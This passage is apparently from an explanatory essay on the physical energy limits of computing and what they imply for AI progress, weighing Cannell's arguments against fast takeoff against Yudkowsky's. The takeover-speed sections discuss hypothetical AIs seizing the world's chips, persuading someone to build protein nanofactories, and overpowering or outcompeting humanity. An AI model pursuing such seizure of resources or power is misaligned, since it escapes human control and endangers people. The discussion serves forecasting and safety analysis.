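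Since 2023, chips have achieved little of the possible 200-fold improvement in efficiency. At 16-bit precision, a single Rubin processor performs about 2.2 × 10^12 operations per joule, 1.6 times as many as the H100, which leaves room for a further improvement of about 130-fold. Ho and colleagues report that the efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, efficiency would have risen 2.8-fold since the H100's launch in 2022.

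Most of the recent progress in efficiency came from lower precision. Rubin does 14 times as many 4-bit operations per joule as the H100 does 16-bit ones. But the limit is also higher for 4-bit operations, and Rubin is still about 240 times below it. Chip designers can't keep lowering precision indefinitely, because a number needs at least one bit.

The limit applies only to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from arithmetic and lose their signal energy at each step. Engineers are working on alternatives to each of these features.

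### Keeping memory and arithmetic together

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's layout. They contain many small processors, each with its own memory, which send each other spikes only when there is information to pass on. A processor that receives no spikes does little work, and not much data has to travel far.

Intel's Loihi 2 works this way. In 2024 Intel rated Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, at over 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule on conventional neural networks. That is only about twice the rating of a Rubin site. Larger energy savings depend on networks in which most neurons are silent most of the time, as in the brain. Leading language models rely on large dense multiplications, so they would need substantial redesign to benefit.

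In-memory chips do arithmetic where the numbers are stored. Each memory element is a resistor whose conductance represents a weight. When the chip applies a voltage to an element, the current through it equals the voltage times the conductance. Currents from many elements add up on a shared wire, so a grid of elements can do thousands of multiplications and additions at once without moving any weights.

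In 2023, an IBM chip with 35 million such elements reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule in speech recognition. The difficulty is precision, because the conductances drift over time and noise disturbs the currents. Converting the results back into digital numbers also takes energy.

### Sending data with light

Unlike an electrical signal, light in a glass fibre or a channel on a chip doesn't have to charge a wire. Nearly all the energy goes to producing the light at one end and detecting it at the other, so a few extra metres add little to the energy used.

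In 2025 a team led from Columbia University demonstrated an optical link between chips. Its sending and receiving circuits used about 120 femtojoules per bit, compared with Ho and colleagues' figure of 1,000 to 10,000 for electrical links. Optical links are already common between computers in data centres, but lasers and optical parts are much larger than transistors and hard to combine with them. Light therefore helps most over longer distances, and it does not reduce the energy used by the arithmetic itself.

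### Getting the signal energy back

In an ordinary circuit, charge flows onto a wire across the full supply voltage and loses about ½CV² as heat, where C is now the capacitance of the whole wire. An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so the charge crosses only a small voltage difference at a time. It later lowers the voltage to recover the charge. If the wire has resistance R and the voltage rises over a time T, the loss is about (RC/T) × CV². A rise lasting 20 times RC loses a tenth as much energy as an abrupt one.

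Such circuits are the most direct route to the reversible computing that Bennett described, and engineers can build them from ordinary transistors. But the circuits run more slowly, leak current for longer during each step, and need a power supply that can recover and return energy with little loss. Ho and colleagues add that designers would have to rework chips substantially because signals arrive at slightly different times.

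Superconducting circuits avoid electrical resistance and have come much closer to the Landauer limit. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov, 2025) describes a ring of 256 superconducting switches, called Josephson junctions, around which tiny magnetic vortices carried bits. From the current and voltage, the researchers calculated that moving a bit one step released less than kT ln 2 of heat at 4.2 kelvin, with the vortices circling the ring up to 1.4 billion times a second.

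This doesn't break Landauer's rule, because the ring moves information without erasing any. Moving data is also the simplest thing a computer does. When the researchers added more complicated devices of a type proposed for reversible logic, each step used about 16 times as much energy as the limit. The circuits are very large too. The junctions in the ring are 50 micrometres apart, while transistors on an H100 are about 0.1 micrometres apart on average.

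### Using heat as a source of randomness

Some AI methods produce pictures or text by drawing random samples from a complicated probability distribution. An ordinary chip generates random numbers with arithmetic and then does much more arithmetic to turn them into samples from that distribution. In a thermodynamic sampling chip, thermal noise flips circuits between 0 and 1. Connections between the circuits make some combinations of 0s and 1s more likely than others, so the chip's fluctuations produce the samples.

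Extropic, a company developing such chips, estimated in 2025 that they could generate small pictures of clothing with about 10,000 times less energy than a graphics processor. The estimate came from simulating a large chip, and the company had measured only small circuits that produce random bits. A result on such a simple task is also weak evidence of similar savings in language models, which spend most of their energy calculating probabilities and very little drawing samples from them.

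### A superconducting bit near the Landauer limit

*'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, October 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that runs at an estimated five times the Landauer limit. According to the headline, refrigeration would considerably shrink the bit's claimed "million-fold edge" over today's chips.

The story is based on *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026). The researchers cooled a thin strip of niobium to 4.2 kelvin and trapped a single magnetic vortex in it. Irregularities in the metal gave the vortex two resting places a few nanometres apart, which could stand for 0 and 1. A current through the strip pushed the vortex back and forth, while a tiny magnetic sensor above it tracked the movement. The researchers used the force on the vortex, and how far its movement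 lagged behind that force, to calculate the energy used.

They estimated the energy of an erasure by simulating it with a model that matched their measurements. They didn't measure it directly because their method needs a steady back-and-forth motion, whereas an erasure has to start from an unknown state. The simulated erasure used about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 cycles a second. They expect about ten times the limit at 250 million cycles a second, if the energy levels off at higher speeds as it did for other pairs of resting places.

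Five times the limit at 4.2 kelvin is 2 × 10^-22 joules. By Ho and colleagues' figures, switching an ordinary logic gate takes at least 10^-16 joules, or about 500,000 times as much. That is roughly the advantage in the headline. Cooling the bit with even a perfect refrigerator would multiply its energy use by 71 and reduce the advantage to a factor of about 7,000. This calculation leaves out the energy used by the circuits that would write and read the bit.

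The bit would also lose its information within a fraction of a millisecond, because heat made the vortex hop thousands of times a second between the two resting places used for the estimate. Other pairs of resting places held the vortex much more firmly, and the researchers calculated that one pair would keep it in place for days. But moving the vortex from one place to the other in these pairs took more energy.

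## How much room do the limits leave for better artificial minds?

Better chips, better software and more chips can each improve an artificial mind. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much progress all three could bring. Forethought describes the estimate as a rough note shared for feedback.

The note measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better software. If a new training method produces an equally good model with a tenth of the computing, effective compute rises tenfold on the same hardware. The table gives the possible gains in orders of magnitude. The last column changes the inputs that look wrong or out of date, for reasons explained below.

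| Source of improvement | Forethought, March 2025 | With changed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 10 |
| Better chips, using today's kind of transistor | 2 | 2 |
| Better chips, at the Landauer limit | 6 | 5 to 6.5 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | 5 | 5 |
| More chips, powered by all the Sun's light | 14 | 14 |

The gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. If chips reach the Landauer limit, Forethought's total is 18 orders of magnitude for software and chips together, 23 with all the sunlight on Earth, and 32 with all the light of the Sun.

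### Better chips, and more of them

The figure of two orders of magnitude for today's kind of transistor comes from the study of CMOS by Ho and colleagues. Forethought bases its figure for the Landauer limit on the roughly 3 × 10^20 bits that a joule can erase at room temperature. It assumes each 8-bit operation erases ten bits, which gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. Chips in early 2025 achieved about 10^13 FLOP/J, which leaves a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Using Rubin's 8-bit rating of 7 × 10^12 FLOP/J for a whole site hardly changes the result.

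Ten bits per operation is a generous assumption, since an ordinary 8-bit multiplier erases about 512. With 512, the limit is about 7 × 10^17 FLOP/J, only 100,000 times better than a Rubin site. Forethought's figure is 50 times higher, and reaching it would require reversible computing inside each multiplication, although Forethought presents it as a limit for non-reversible machines. Engineers who could build such a chip would have little reason to stop at that limit.

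In estimating how much the number of chips could grow, Forethought considers only the electricity to run them, not materials or factories. It estimates that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply another 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the electricity available for AI chips by about 300,000.

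The factor of 3,000 is a very high ceiling. If it applies to all the energy people use, and not just electricity, the limit would be about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Today's solar panels couldn't collect that much even if they covered the whole Earth.

Capturing all the Sun's light would add another factor of a billion, but the computers would be too far apart to form one quick mind. A shell of computers that absorbed all that light and stayed at 300 kelvin would need a radius about 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun to radiate its heat away fast enough. Light would take nearly half an hour to cross it. The shell could hold an enormous number of minds, or a single mind that needed half an hour to combine information from all its parts.

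### How much computing does it take to train a mind?

Forethought's software figure is the largest of those within reach on Earth, and the least certain. It starts by comparing a person with GPT-6, which didn't yet exist. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years performs about 10^24 FLOPs. Forethought estimated that OpenAI would use 10^29 FLOPs to train GPT-6, assuming that training compute would grow as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If GPT-6's computations were about as useful as a person's, the person would have learned with 100,000 times less compute, which accounts for five of the twelve orders of magnitude.

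GPT-6 needed far less computing than that. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI raised training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation until GPT-5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOPs to stay on the trend, so GPT-6 would have needed 10^29. But GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5.

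Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, thinks OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less computing. Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, and then train it further on tasks such as solving problems. The second stage used to take about a hundredth as much computing as the first. Around 2024, researchers learned to use the second stage to teach models to reason at length, and Epoch AI estimates that this let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the first-stage computing. The estimate is based on limited data and varies with the test.

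Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs. That is nearly a thousand times a person's 10^24, a gap of about three orders of magnitude rather than five. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a model would reach Forethought's figure of 10^29 FLOPs about three years after GPT-6 Astra.

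Other leading models use less. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10^26 FLOPs each, and often much less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That puts them within a factor of 100 of a person. In the discussion of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". About half the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest.

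The human side of the comparison is less certain. If the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^22 FLOPs in 30 years, and GPT-6 Astra's training used nearly 100,000 times as much. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the total is 10^26, and most of 2026's Claude models learned with less computing than a person does. So depending on the brain estimate and the model, people are anywhere from nearly 100,000 times more efficient to no more efficient. The comparison also treats the trained model and the adult as equally capable, although each can do things the other can't.

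### Gains beyond the brain

Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude to the gap between models and people, to allow for learners better than people. The total was originally 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Replacing the assumed GPT-6 with the real one lowers the total to between 7 and 13, with a midpoint of 10.

Forethought gives sensible reasons to expect some gain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of what they study could be better chosen. The brain learns from too little data for its size, is constrained by biology, and evolved by blind search. People also differ a lot in ability.

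A person who has studied for 20,000 hours by the age of 30 has spent about a thirteenth of their life studying. Even if everything they learned in the other hours were useless, studying constantly would improve learning by a factor of 13, or about one order of magnitude. We can't make a similar estimate of the gain from a learning algorithm better than the brain's.

The range of 4 to 10 comes from a longer study by Davidson and Houlden. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson said he had interviewed people about ways to improve on the brain, asked them to guess how large the gains would be, and had others review the results. He called the estimates "especially speculative". They include an allowance for other possible improvements, which he added because a reviewer suggested there might be some and he didn't want to bias the answer downwards.

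In the best experiments on learning from less data, ensembles of models can learn from a fifth or a tenth of the usual text, but they use more computing to do it. These results therefore don't help estimate how much computing could be saved.

So about three of the software estimate's orders of magnitude rest on quantities that researchers have at least tried to estimate from evidence. The rest are guesses, though they may well be good ones, since it would be surprising if the first general learner that evolution produced were also the best possible one. Unlike the estimate for chips, however, these guesses aren't derived from physics.

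### Learning and control per joule

Effective compute measures what goes into a mind, but Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, tried to measure its output and find the most it could produce per joule of energy.

One measure of a system's efficiency is learning per joule, the number of new bits about its surroundings that it stores for each joule it uses. Another is control per joule, which depends on how many different outcomes the system can reliably bring about. A robot that can put a room into any one of eight distinguishable states has three bits of control, while a robot whose actions make no difference has none.

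Their limit on learning follows from three steps.

1. As a learner takes in data, the information it gains about the data is at most (Q/T + ΔS)/(k ln 2) bits. Q is the heat it releases, T the temperature, and ΔS the change in the entropy of its memory.
2. The learner can't find out more about whatever produced the data than it finds out about the data.
3. If the learner keeps reusing the same memory, the memory's entropy can't keep rising, so ΔS averages zero. The learner then gains at most Q/(kT ln 2) bits.

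At room temperature, the Landauer limit allows a computer to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule. A finite memory has to erase old information to make room for new information, and erasing it releases heat.

The argument depends on the learner reusing its memory. With an endless supply of blank memory, the learner could copy in new facts using reversible gates and, by working slowly enough, release as little heat as we like. But blanking that memory took energy somewhere else, and Takahashi and Hayashi show that the ceiling returns once that energy is counted. They have no equally firm proof for control, though they consider a ceiling of the same order plausible.

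Brains and computers are both far below this ceiling. A person who takes in 10 bits a second, the rate Zheng and Meister found in behaviour, and runs on 20 watts learns half a bit per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two small language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million weights and one with a billion. The larger model needed 0.45 fewer bits to predict each token of a test, or 450 million fewer bits over a billion tokens. Training it took about 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain was 0.1 bits per joule of extra energy. The choice of a billion tokens was arbitrary, though, and ten billion would have given one bit per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that such figures make sense only when the systems compared follow the same conventions.

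The ceiling on learning limits how much new information a system can store per joule, but not how much energy it can use or how well it uses what it knows. Suppose the rules of chess take 10,000 bits to write down. A perfect learner could store them while releasing about 3 × 10^-17 joules. Playing well takes far more computation, but the rules already determine the best move in every position, so the ceiling on learning doesn't limit how strong a player could be.

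Takahashi and Hayashi's discussion of scaling is more useful for judging what an order of magnitude is worth. As training compute C grows, the average number of bits a model needs to predict a token typically falls as

ℓ = ℓ∞ + aC^-α,

where ℓ∞ is the part that no amount of computing removes. If α is 0.05, a typical value, ten times the computing removes about 11 percent of the avoidable error. Twelve orders of magnitude would still leave a quarter of it. That sounds like a poor return, but small improvements in prediction have often come with large improvements in what models can do. An order of magnitude of effective compute is certainly not a tenfold increase in intelligence, and nobody knows the exchange rate.

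### Would a superintelligence use too much energy?

Stiefel and Coggan reach a very different conclusion about how much room there is. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from today's kind of chips would need far more power than any industrial country generates. They multiply four numbers:

- a brain's power, which they put at 12 watts
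- how much less efficient computers are than brains, 2.7 × 10^13
- the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, 8 billion
- how far it must surpass them, which they put at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The machine would need 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output. If it had to surpass only one person, it would need 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

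Nearly everything depends on the second number, which comes from the Blue Brain Project's detailed simulation of mouse brain tissue, including its cells and molecules. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. At that rate, simulating one second of activity in a human brain would take 7.8 × 10^13 joules, while the brain itself uses 12 joules per second. Those figures give a ratio of 6.5 × 10^12, about a quarter of the one Stiefel and Coggan used, but a factor of four hardly matters in an estimate like this.

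The simulation does a huge amount of arithmetic that the brain doesn't need in order to think. Simulating a whole human brain this way in real time would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP/s. That is 400 million times the middle estimate of 10^15, and about 65 times the number of bits the brain could erase per second even if it worked exactly at the Landauer limit.

A less detailed simulation needs far less power. *AHaH Computing* (2014) scaled up an IBM simulation of a billion simplified neurons and estimated that simulating a human cortex in real time would take about 7 gigawatts. This is 11,000 times less than the Blue Brain figure, even though the hardware was older.

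Stiefel and Coggan anticipate the objection. They agree that a machine needn't copy the brain's biology, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation, which clever programming can't reduce. They compare this to a car and an ox, which need the same energy to pull a cart. The comparison is good, but it works against them, because the energy needed depends on the cart (the task), and they estimated the computation by simulating the ox (the brain).

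They also allow that a machine without the biological detail might be 1,000 times more efficient, but say this would not solve the problem. It would for a single brain, because the power needed would fall to 9.7 × 10^11 watts, which is less than American generating capacity. An earlier version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, assumed 8 million people instead of 8 billion and a simulation ten times slower, and its main estimate was 100 times lower.

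We can test the ratio against existing machines. In measurements by Zeinali and colleagues, the language model GLM 5.2 used 0.43 million joules per professional task and saved an expert 1.64 hours on average. If computers were 2.7 × 10^13 times less efficient than a 12-watt brain, 1.64 hours of mental work would take about 2 × 10^18 joules, or all the electricity the world generates in six days. The ratio overestimates the energy needed for tasks such as accounting and factory scheduling by a factor of trillions, so it is a poor guide to the energy needed for harder work, even though GLM 5.2 is not a superintelligence and office tasks are only part of human thought.

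The argument still has some force if a superintelligence must match all of humanity three times over. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and Rubin's 8-bit rating, each brain-equivalent takes 143 watts, so 24 billion of them would take 3,400 gigawatts, roughly all the electricity the world now generates. At the CMOS limit they would need about 20 gigawatts. But most people aren't working on the problems a superintelligence would be built to solve, and it is hard to see why a machine would have to match all of them to be far more capable than the best person.

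### What one gigawatt could run

The largest AI sites now use about a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle, a data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic, has the computing power of 700,000 H100 processors and uses 1.1 gigawatts. The table shows how many brain-equivalents a gigawatt could run on different hardware, taking a brain-equivalent as 10^15 FLOP/s. The figures are for 8-bit operations, except New Carlisle's, which is for 16-bit operations.

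| Hardware | FLOP/J | Brain-equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 6 × 10^11 | 640,000 |
| Rubin processors at their full rating | 7 × 10^12 | 7 million |
| Human brains at 20 watts | 5 × 10^13 | 50 million |
| The CMOS limit | 1.2 × 10^15 | 1.2 billion |
| The Landauer limit, 512 bits erased per operation | 7 × 10^17 | 700 billion |
| The Landauer limit, ten bits erased per operation | 3.5 × 10^19 | 35 trillion |

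Every machine in the table could run 100 times as many brain-equivalents if the brain performs 10^13 FLOP/s, but only a hundredth as many if it performs 10^17. Real chips also run below their rated speed. At 40 percent of that speed, a gigawatt of Rubin processors would run about 3 million brain-equivalents. The figure of 1.2 billion for the CMOS limit is optimistic because it leaves out the energy for fetching data from memory.

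Memory is a tighter constraint than arithmetic for some uses. If a brain stores about one byte per synapse, it holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes, while a Rubin processor has about 0.3 terabytes of fast memory. A gigawatt site with 400,000 of these processors could hold only about 100 to 1,000 different brains at once. To use all its arithmetic capacity, the site would have to run thousands of copies of each brain, with all copies of a brain sharing one set of stored weights. Present hardware is therefore much better suited to running many copies of a few minds than many different minds.

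Software that needed as little computation to learn as a person does could be trained much faster at the same site. Running at 40 percent of its 8-bit rating, the site would take about four days to perform the 9.4 × 10^26 FLOPs that went into GPT-6 Astra. It would perform the 10^24 FLOPs of a person's first 30 years in six minutes, provided that the learning could be spread across all the chips at once.

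## Would a brain near the limit rule out superintelligence or slow its arrival?

Cannell doesn't claim that the brain's efficiency rules out superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all mental work. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he called it "obvious" that AI will become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on much more power. He argues only that this won't happen suddenly.

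Forecasters call the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a takeoff, and a fast takeoff takes days to months. Cannell argues against the fastest kind, in which one system goes from the abilities of a single person to those of a whole civilisation within days or hours, though he thinks it is possible but unlikely. In a reply to critics under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, he said he expected mostly smooth, though transformative, progress until about 2048, when growth would become explosive.

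The speed of takeoff matters for safety because a sudden one may give people only one chance to build a system with acceptable goals, whereas a slow one lets them learn from failures. But a slow takeoff isn't necessarily safe. Cannell thinks that if AI causes human extinction, it will probably do so by gradually outcompeting people economically.

### The argument step by step

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* contains the fullest version of the argument, which has five premises.

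1. Capability needs computation. To change the world reliably, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to, and learning to predict a complicated world takes an enormous amount of training.
2. The brain is near the practical limit for conventional hardware, so a machine that matches its efficiency has little left to gain from better chips.
3. The brain's software is reasonably near a limit too. Cannell expects some further gains, but thinks AI will use up many of them just to reach human level.
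4. New chips take months or years to make.
5. The world has too few existing chips for an AI to gain much by taking them over.

It follows that an AI can't gain many orders of magnitude in days. Cannell sums up the possible sources of a gain in a formula:

capability ≤ (capability per FLOP) × (FLOP per joule) × joules.

A second version of the formula replaces joules with dollars, and the lower of the two results applies. Software determines capability per FLOP, chips determine FLOP per joule, and the supply of machines and power determines the number of joules. For a sudden takeoff, at least one of these three must rise suddenly.

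Yudkowsky has described how an AI could avoid waiting for new chips. It would persuade someone to mix proteins that assemble themselves into a microscopic factory, which would then build more advanced machinery molecule by molecule. Cannell thinks living cells are already about as good as such machines can be. He says computers grown this way would resemble brains in vats and would need years or decades to learn anything.

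He supports the software premise with the example of video games. Each new generation of chips made new kinds of game possible, and programmers needed only a few years to find out what the chips could do. No programmer could run a modern game engine on a 1970s Atari console. This is a good example of a hardware limit, but it is weaker evidence about learning, because a game programmer knows roughly what the finished game should look like, while nobody knows what the best learning algorithm looks like or how long it would take to find.

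### What an AI could do with every chip in the world

In 2023 Cannell estimated how far an AI could improve itself if it controlled every suitable chip. Nvidia's annual revenue was $27 billion and a high-end processor cost about $27,000, so he inferred that the company sold a few hundred thousand of them a year. They last a few years, so the world had fewer than a million, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s.

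He assumed that training a human-level AI takes between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOPs, based on the computing a brain does in 32 years. Each further level of ability would need a new training run ten times as large as the last. The table repeats his calculation for late 2026, assuming a stock equal to 20 million H100 processors, or about 29 sites the size of New Carlisle.

| | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
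| Stock of high-end processors | 1 million | 20 million (assumed) |
| FLOPs per day at full speed | 9 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| FLOPs per week at full speed | 6 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^28 |
| Levels above human in a week, if human level takes 10^26 FLOPs | 0 | 2 |
| Levels above human in a week, if human level takes 10^24 FLOPs | 2 | 4 |

Cannell put the last figure for 2023 at "perhaps 3", but by his own assumptions the third level alone would have taken nearly 12 days.

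An AI would be very unlikely to get all the chips. Cannell, who runs a market for renting processors, guessed that only about a tenth were available to rent at any time, and that renting them all would cost over $1 million an hour. He also thought that spreading one training run across the world might waste 90 to 99 percent of the computing power. With a tenth of the 2026 stock, an AI would gain one level fewer in each case.

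Training a successor to GPT-6 Astra with ten times its training compute would take 9.4 × 10^27 FLOPs. At 40 percent of their rated speed, the assumed 20 million processors would finish in two weeks, and New Carlisle alone would take about 13 months.

So the bound is looser than it was in 2023, but it still rules out the most extreme scenarios if the gains come only from hardware, a condition Cannell himself states. The estimate fails if a better method can reach the next level without a larger training run, as probably happened with GPT-5.

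### Using more power

A limit on how much a mind can do with each joule doesn't stop it from using more joules. Habryka, another participant in the debate, argued that even if Cannell was right about the brain, a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

Cannell replied in April 2023 that a typical large power plant, producing about a gigawatt, could run a data centre with roughly a million processors. He estimated that this would cost over $100 billion and require Nvidia to increase its output about tenfold. He also doubted that 100,000 copies of the resulting model could easily overpower humanity. The data centre at New Carlisle now nearly matches the one he described. Habryka was right that energy wouldn't prevent anyone from building one, though it did take years, as Cannell had said it would.

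Training one enormous mind is harder than powering it. Another reader of Cannell's article assumed that a human-level model takes 10^28 FLOPs to train. A model 10,000 times larger would also need about 10,000 times as much data, so training it would take 10^36 FLOPs. All the chips in the 2026 estimate would need 1.6 million years to do that. If the reader's assumptions are right, a single factory-sized brain can't be trained for now, and it would make more sense for a factory to run many smaller minds.

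In the prize discussion, Byrnes said that electricity for an AI that performed as well as a brain but used 1,000 times as much power would still cost well under his local minimum wage. Such a machine would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A comment on *no human brains are not much more efficient than computers* uses a factor of 10,000. At the same price, that would cost $20 an hour, which is above the minimum wage in most places, so electricity would have to be cheaper for the argument to hold at that ratio.

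Cannell accepts that energy won't tightly constrain the first human-level systems. In the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, he estimated that each would use about a kilowatt and cost about $20,000 a year to run on rented data-centre chips, including power. But he expects energy to matter more as the number of machines grows. The 3,400 gigawatts of electricity the world now generates could run only 170 million machines if each used 20 kilowatts. That many machines doing research without rest would still outnumber the world's scientists many times over.

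He does call energy a tight constraint on superintelligence. He reasons that a system able to overpower humanity must be more intelligent than humanity, and therefore needs more computing. Stiefel and Coggan made a similar assumption, and it is just as doubtful here.

### Birds and aircraft

A commenter called Vaniver compared brains to birds. Birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but petroleum supplied calories so cheaply that aircraft didn't need to be efficient. Aircraft soon beat birds at what passengers cared about, such as the time from New York to London. An engineer who judged aircraft by their efficiency might have expected a long struggle to catch up.

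Vaniver thought AI had two similar advantages. A brain has to run on the food an animal can find, whereas a computer can use 200 watts and release the heat into the room for very little money. And although an animal can't add a second brain to its body, people can add a second processor to a computer with little trouble.

Cannell replied that, at his estimated rental costs, a human-level AI would have little or no cost advantage over a low-paid worker and perhaps a tenfold advantage over a programmer or researcher. Demand for the chips to run it would then raise their price until factories could make more.

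That would slow the spread of AI for a while, but it wouldn't make AI less capable. The history of aircraft also partly supports both sides. Aircraft surpassed birds in speed and load without matching their efficiency, so efficiency is a poor guide to what a machine can eventually do. Using a different resource let engineers get around this inefficiency, but regular jet travel still came about half a century after the first powered flight.

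### Copies, speed and culture

An AI can also gain abilities without becoming more efficient. Cannell himself lists several ways: a digital mind could copy itself, share parts with other minds, grow larger than a brain and run much faster.

AI can already read existing text far faster than people can. Cannell estimated that GPT-4 went through more than 100 human lifetimes of text in about three months, over 10,000 times faster than a person could. The chips could work on many parts of the text at once because all of it already existed. When a model writes something new, each word depends on the words before it, so the speed advantage is much smaller. Cannell therefore expects AI to absorb human knowledge far faster than it can gather experience of its own.

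One reader objected that if the brains of other animals are also near the limit, the argument from efficiency would imply that no species could far surpass the others, yet humans did.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell argues that the emergence of humans was a kind of takeoff, and that it can't happen again in the same way. He estimates that a human brain receives about ten times as much training as another primate's, largely because it is three times larger and spends three times as long growing up. That was enough for language, which let knowledge accumulate instead of dying with each animal. He sees no further threshold of the same kind, because language already allows people to learn any kind of mental procedure.

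Cannell concedes a great deal with this explanation, since on his account a tenfold increase in training, with no gain in efficiency, produced a species that dominates all the others. A mind that can learn any procedure may also still carry it out slowly or badly. And AI can pass on knowledge in a way people can't, because a copy starts with everything the original has learned. The human case supports his view mainly on timing, since culture took many thousands of years to build up.

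### Room in software

Byrnes listed the ways a human-level AI might improve quickly: better code, more training and more hardware of the existing kind. He left out better chips because they would take too long. If he is right, the limit on chip efficiency has little effect on whether a takeoff is fast, and the argument depends mostly on Cannell's claim about software.

Cannell's claim about software has much less support than his claim about hardware. As one critic pointed out, Cannell at least tries to rule out every conventional hardware design. His argument about software relies heavily on vision and on the success of neural networks, and doesn't rule out a much better method of reasoning. Cannell admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative", but says his record of predictions supports it. He predicted the success of large neural networks well before it happened.

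He also thinks it is significant that evolution and AI research reached similar designs by different routes. Byrnes thinks this is only weak evidence against a third, much better design. Byrnes's view is more convincing, because AI researchers deliberately borrowed from the brain, so the two searches weren't independent.

Readers also asked why software couldn't improve further on whatever made Einstein smarter than an average person. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that human intelligence seems to level off. About 100 billion people have lived, and he sees no sign that any was ten times as able as John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century.

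Perhaps nobody was, though we have no scale for checking. Even so, natural variation among people shows only what small changes to the human design can do, so we can't use it to find the limit for software that engineers are free to redesign.

### Does Yudkowsky need the million-fold figure?

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argued that engineers could in principle build a general intelligence that needs much less computation than a brain. The thermodynamic figure was one of his reasons. He also argued that fast serial processing greatly reduces the computation some tasks need, and that the brain's software is less than 1 percent as efficient as the theoretical maximum. If that last claim is right, better software alone could raise efficiency more than a hundredfold, however much energy a synapse uses.

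Elsewhere he has used AlphaZero as an example, because it surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell thinks Go is misleading because its rules are so simple that a small, fast network can model the game perfectly, and most of a brain's capacity is wasted on it. The real world is vastly more complicated, so he thinks a very large network is more useful there. A reader replied that programs had also beaten people at Dota 2, a far more complicated video game, and asked how complicated a task would have to be before the brain's advantage appeared.

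Cannell says Yudkowsky's argument "entirely depends on efficiency", because each round of self-improvement has to get more intelligence out of each FLOP, joule or dollar. That is broadly true, but the half-million figure concerns only FLOP per joule. As Habryka pointed out, an AI that rewrites its own program doesn't change the energy efficiency of the chips it runs on. The figure matters only later, when the AI would have to design and build new hardware.

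Yudkowsky's general conclusion therefore doesn't depend on the million-fold figure. An AI could surpass people through better software, more machines or greater speed even if the brain were as energy-efficient as conventional hardware can be. Even if correct, the figure wouldn't establish that a takeoff would be sudden, since chips could take decades to improve that much. If Cannell is right about hardware, nearly all the improvement in a takeoff within days would have to come from software, which makes such a takeoff less likely but doesn't rule it out.

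### The record to late 2026

Cannell wrote that every year without a sudden takeoff is further evidence against one. No AI has gone from the level of a person to that of a civilisation in days. But this is only weak evidence, because on Yudkowsky's view the process would not start until an AI was somewhat better than people at improving AI.

However, AI systems have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, using chips that perform fewer operations per joule than the middle estimate for the brain. Machines evidently didn't need to match the brain's efficiency to surpass people at some very difficult work.

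They also use less power for ordinary work than Cannell expected. In tests by Zeinali and colleagues, the energy GLM 5.2 used on a professional task, averaged over the time it saved an expert, came to about 73 watts. Cannell had estimated a kilowatt. The comparison covers only office tasks and excludes the energy used in training. Foxxe Labs estimates that training a model like GPT-5 takes very roughly 40 million kilowatt-hours, over 11,000 times what a brain uses in 20 years.

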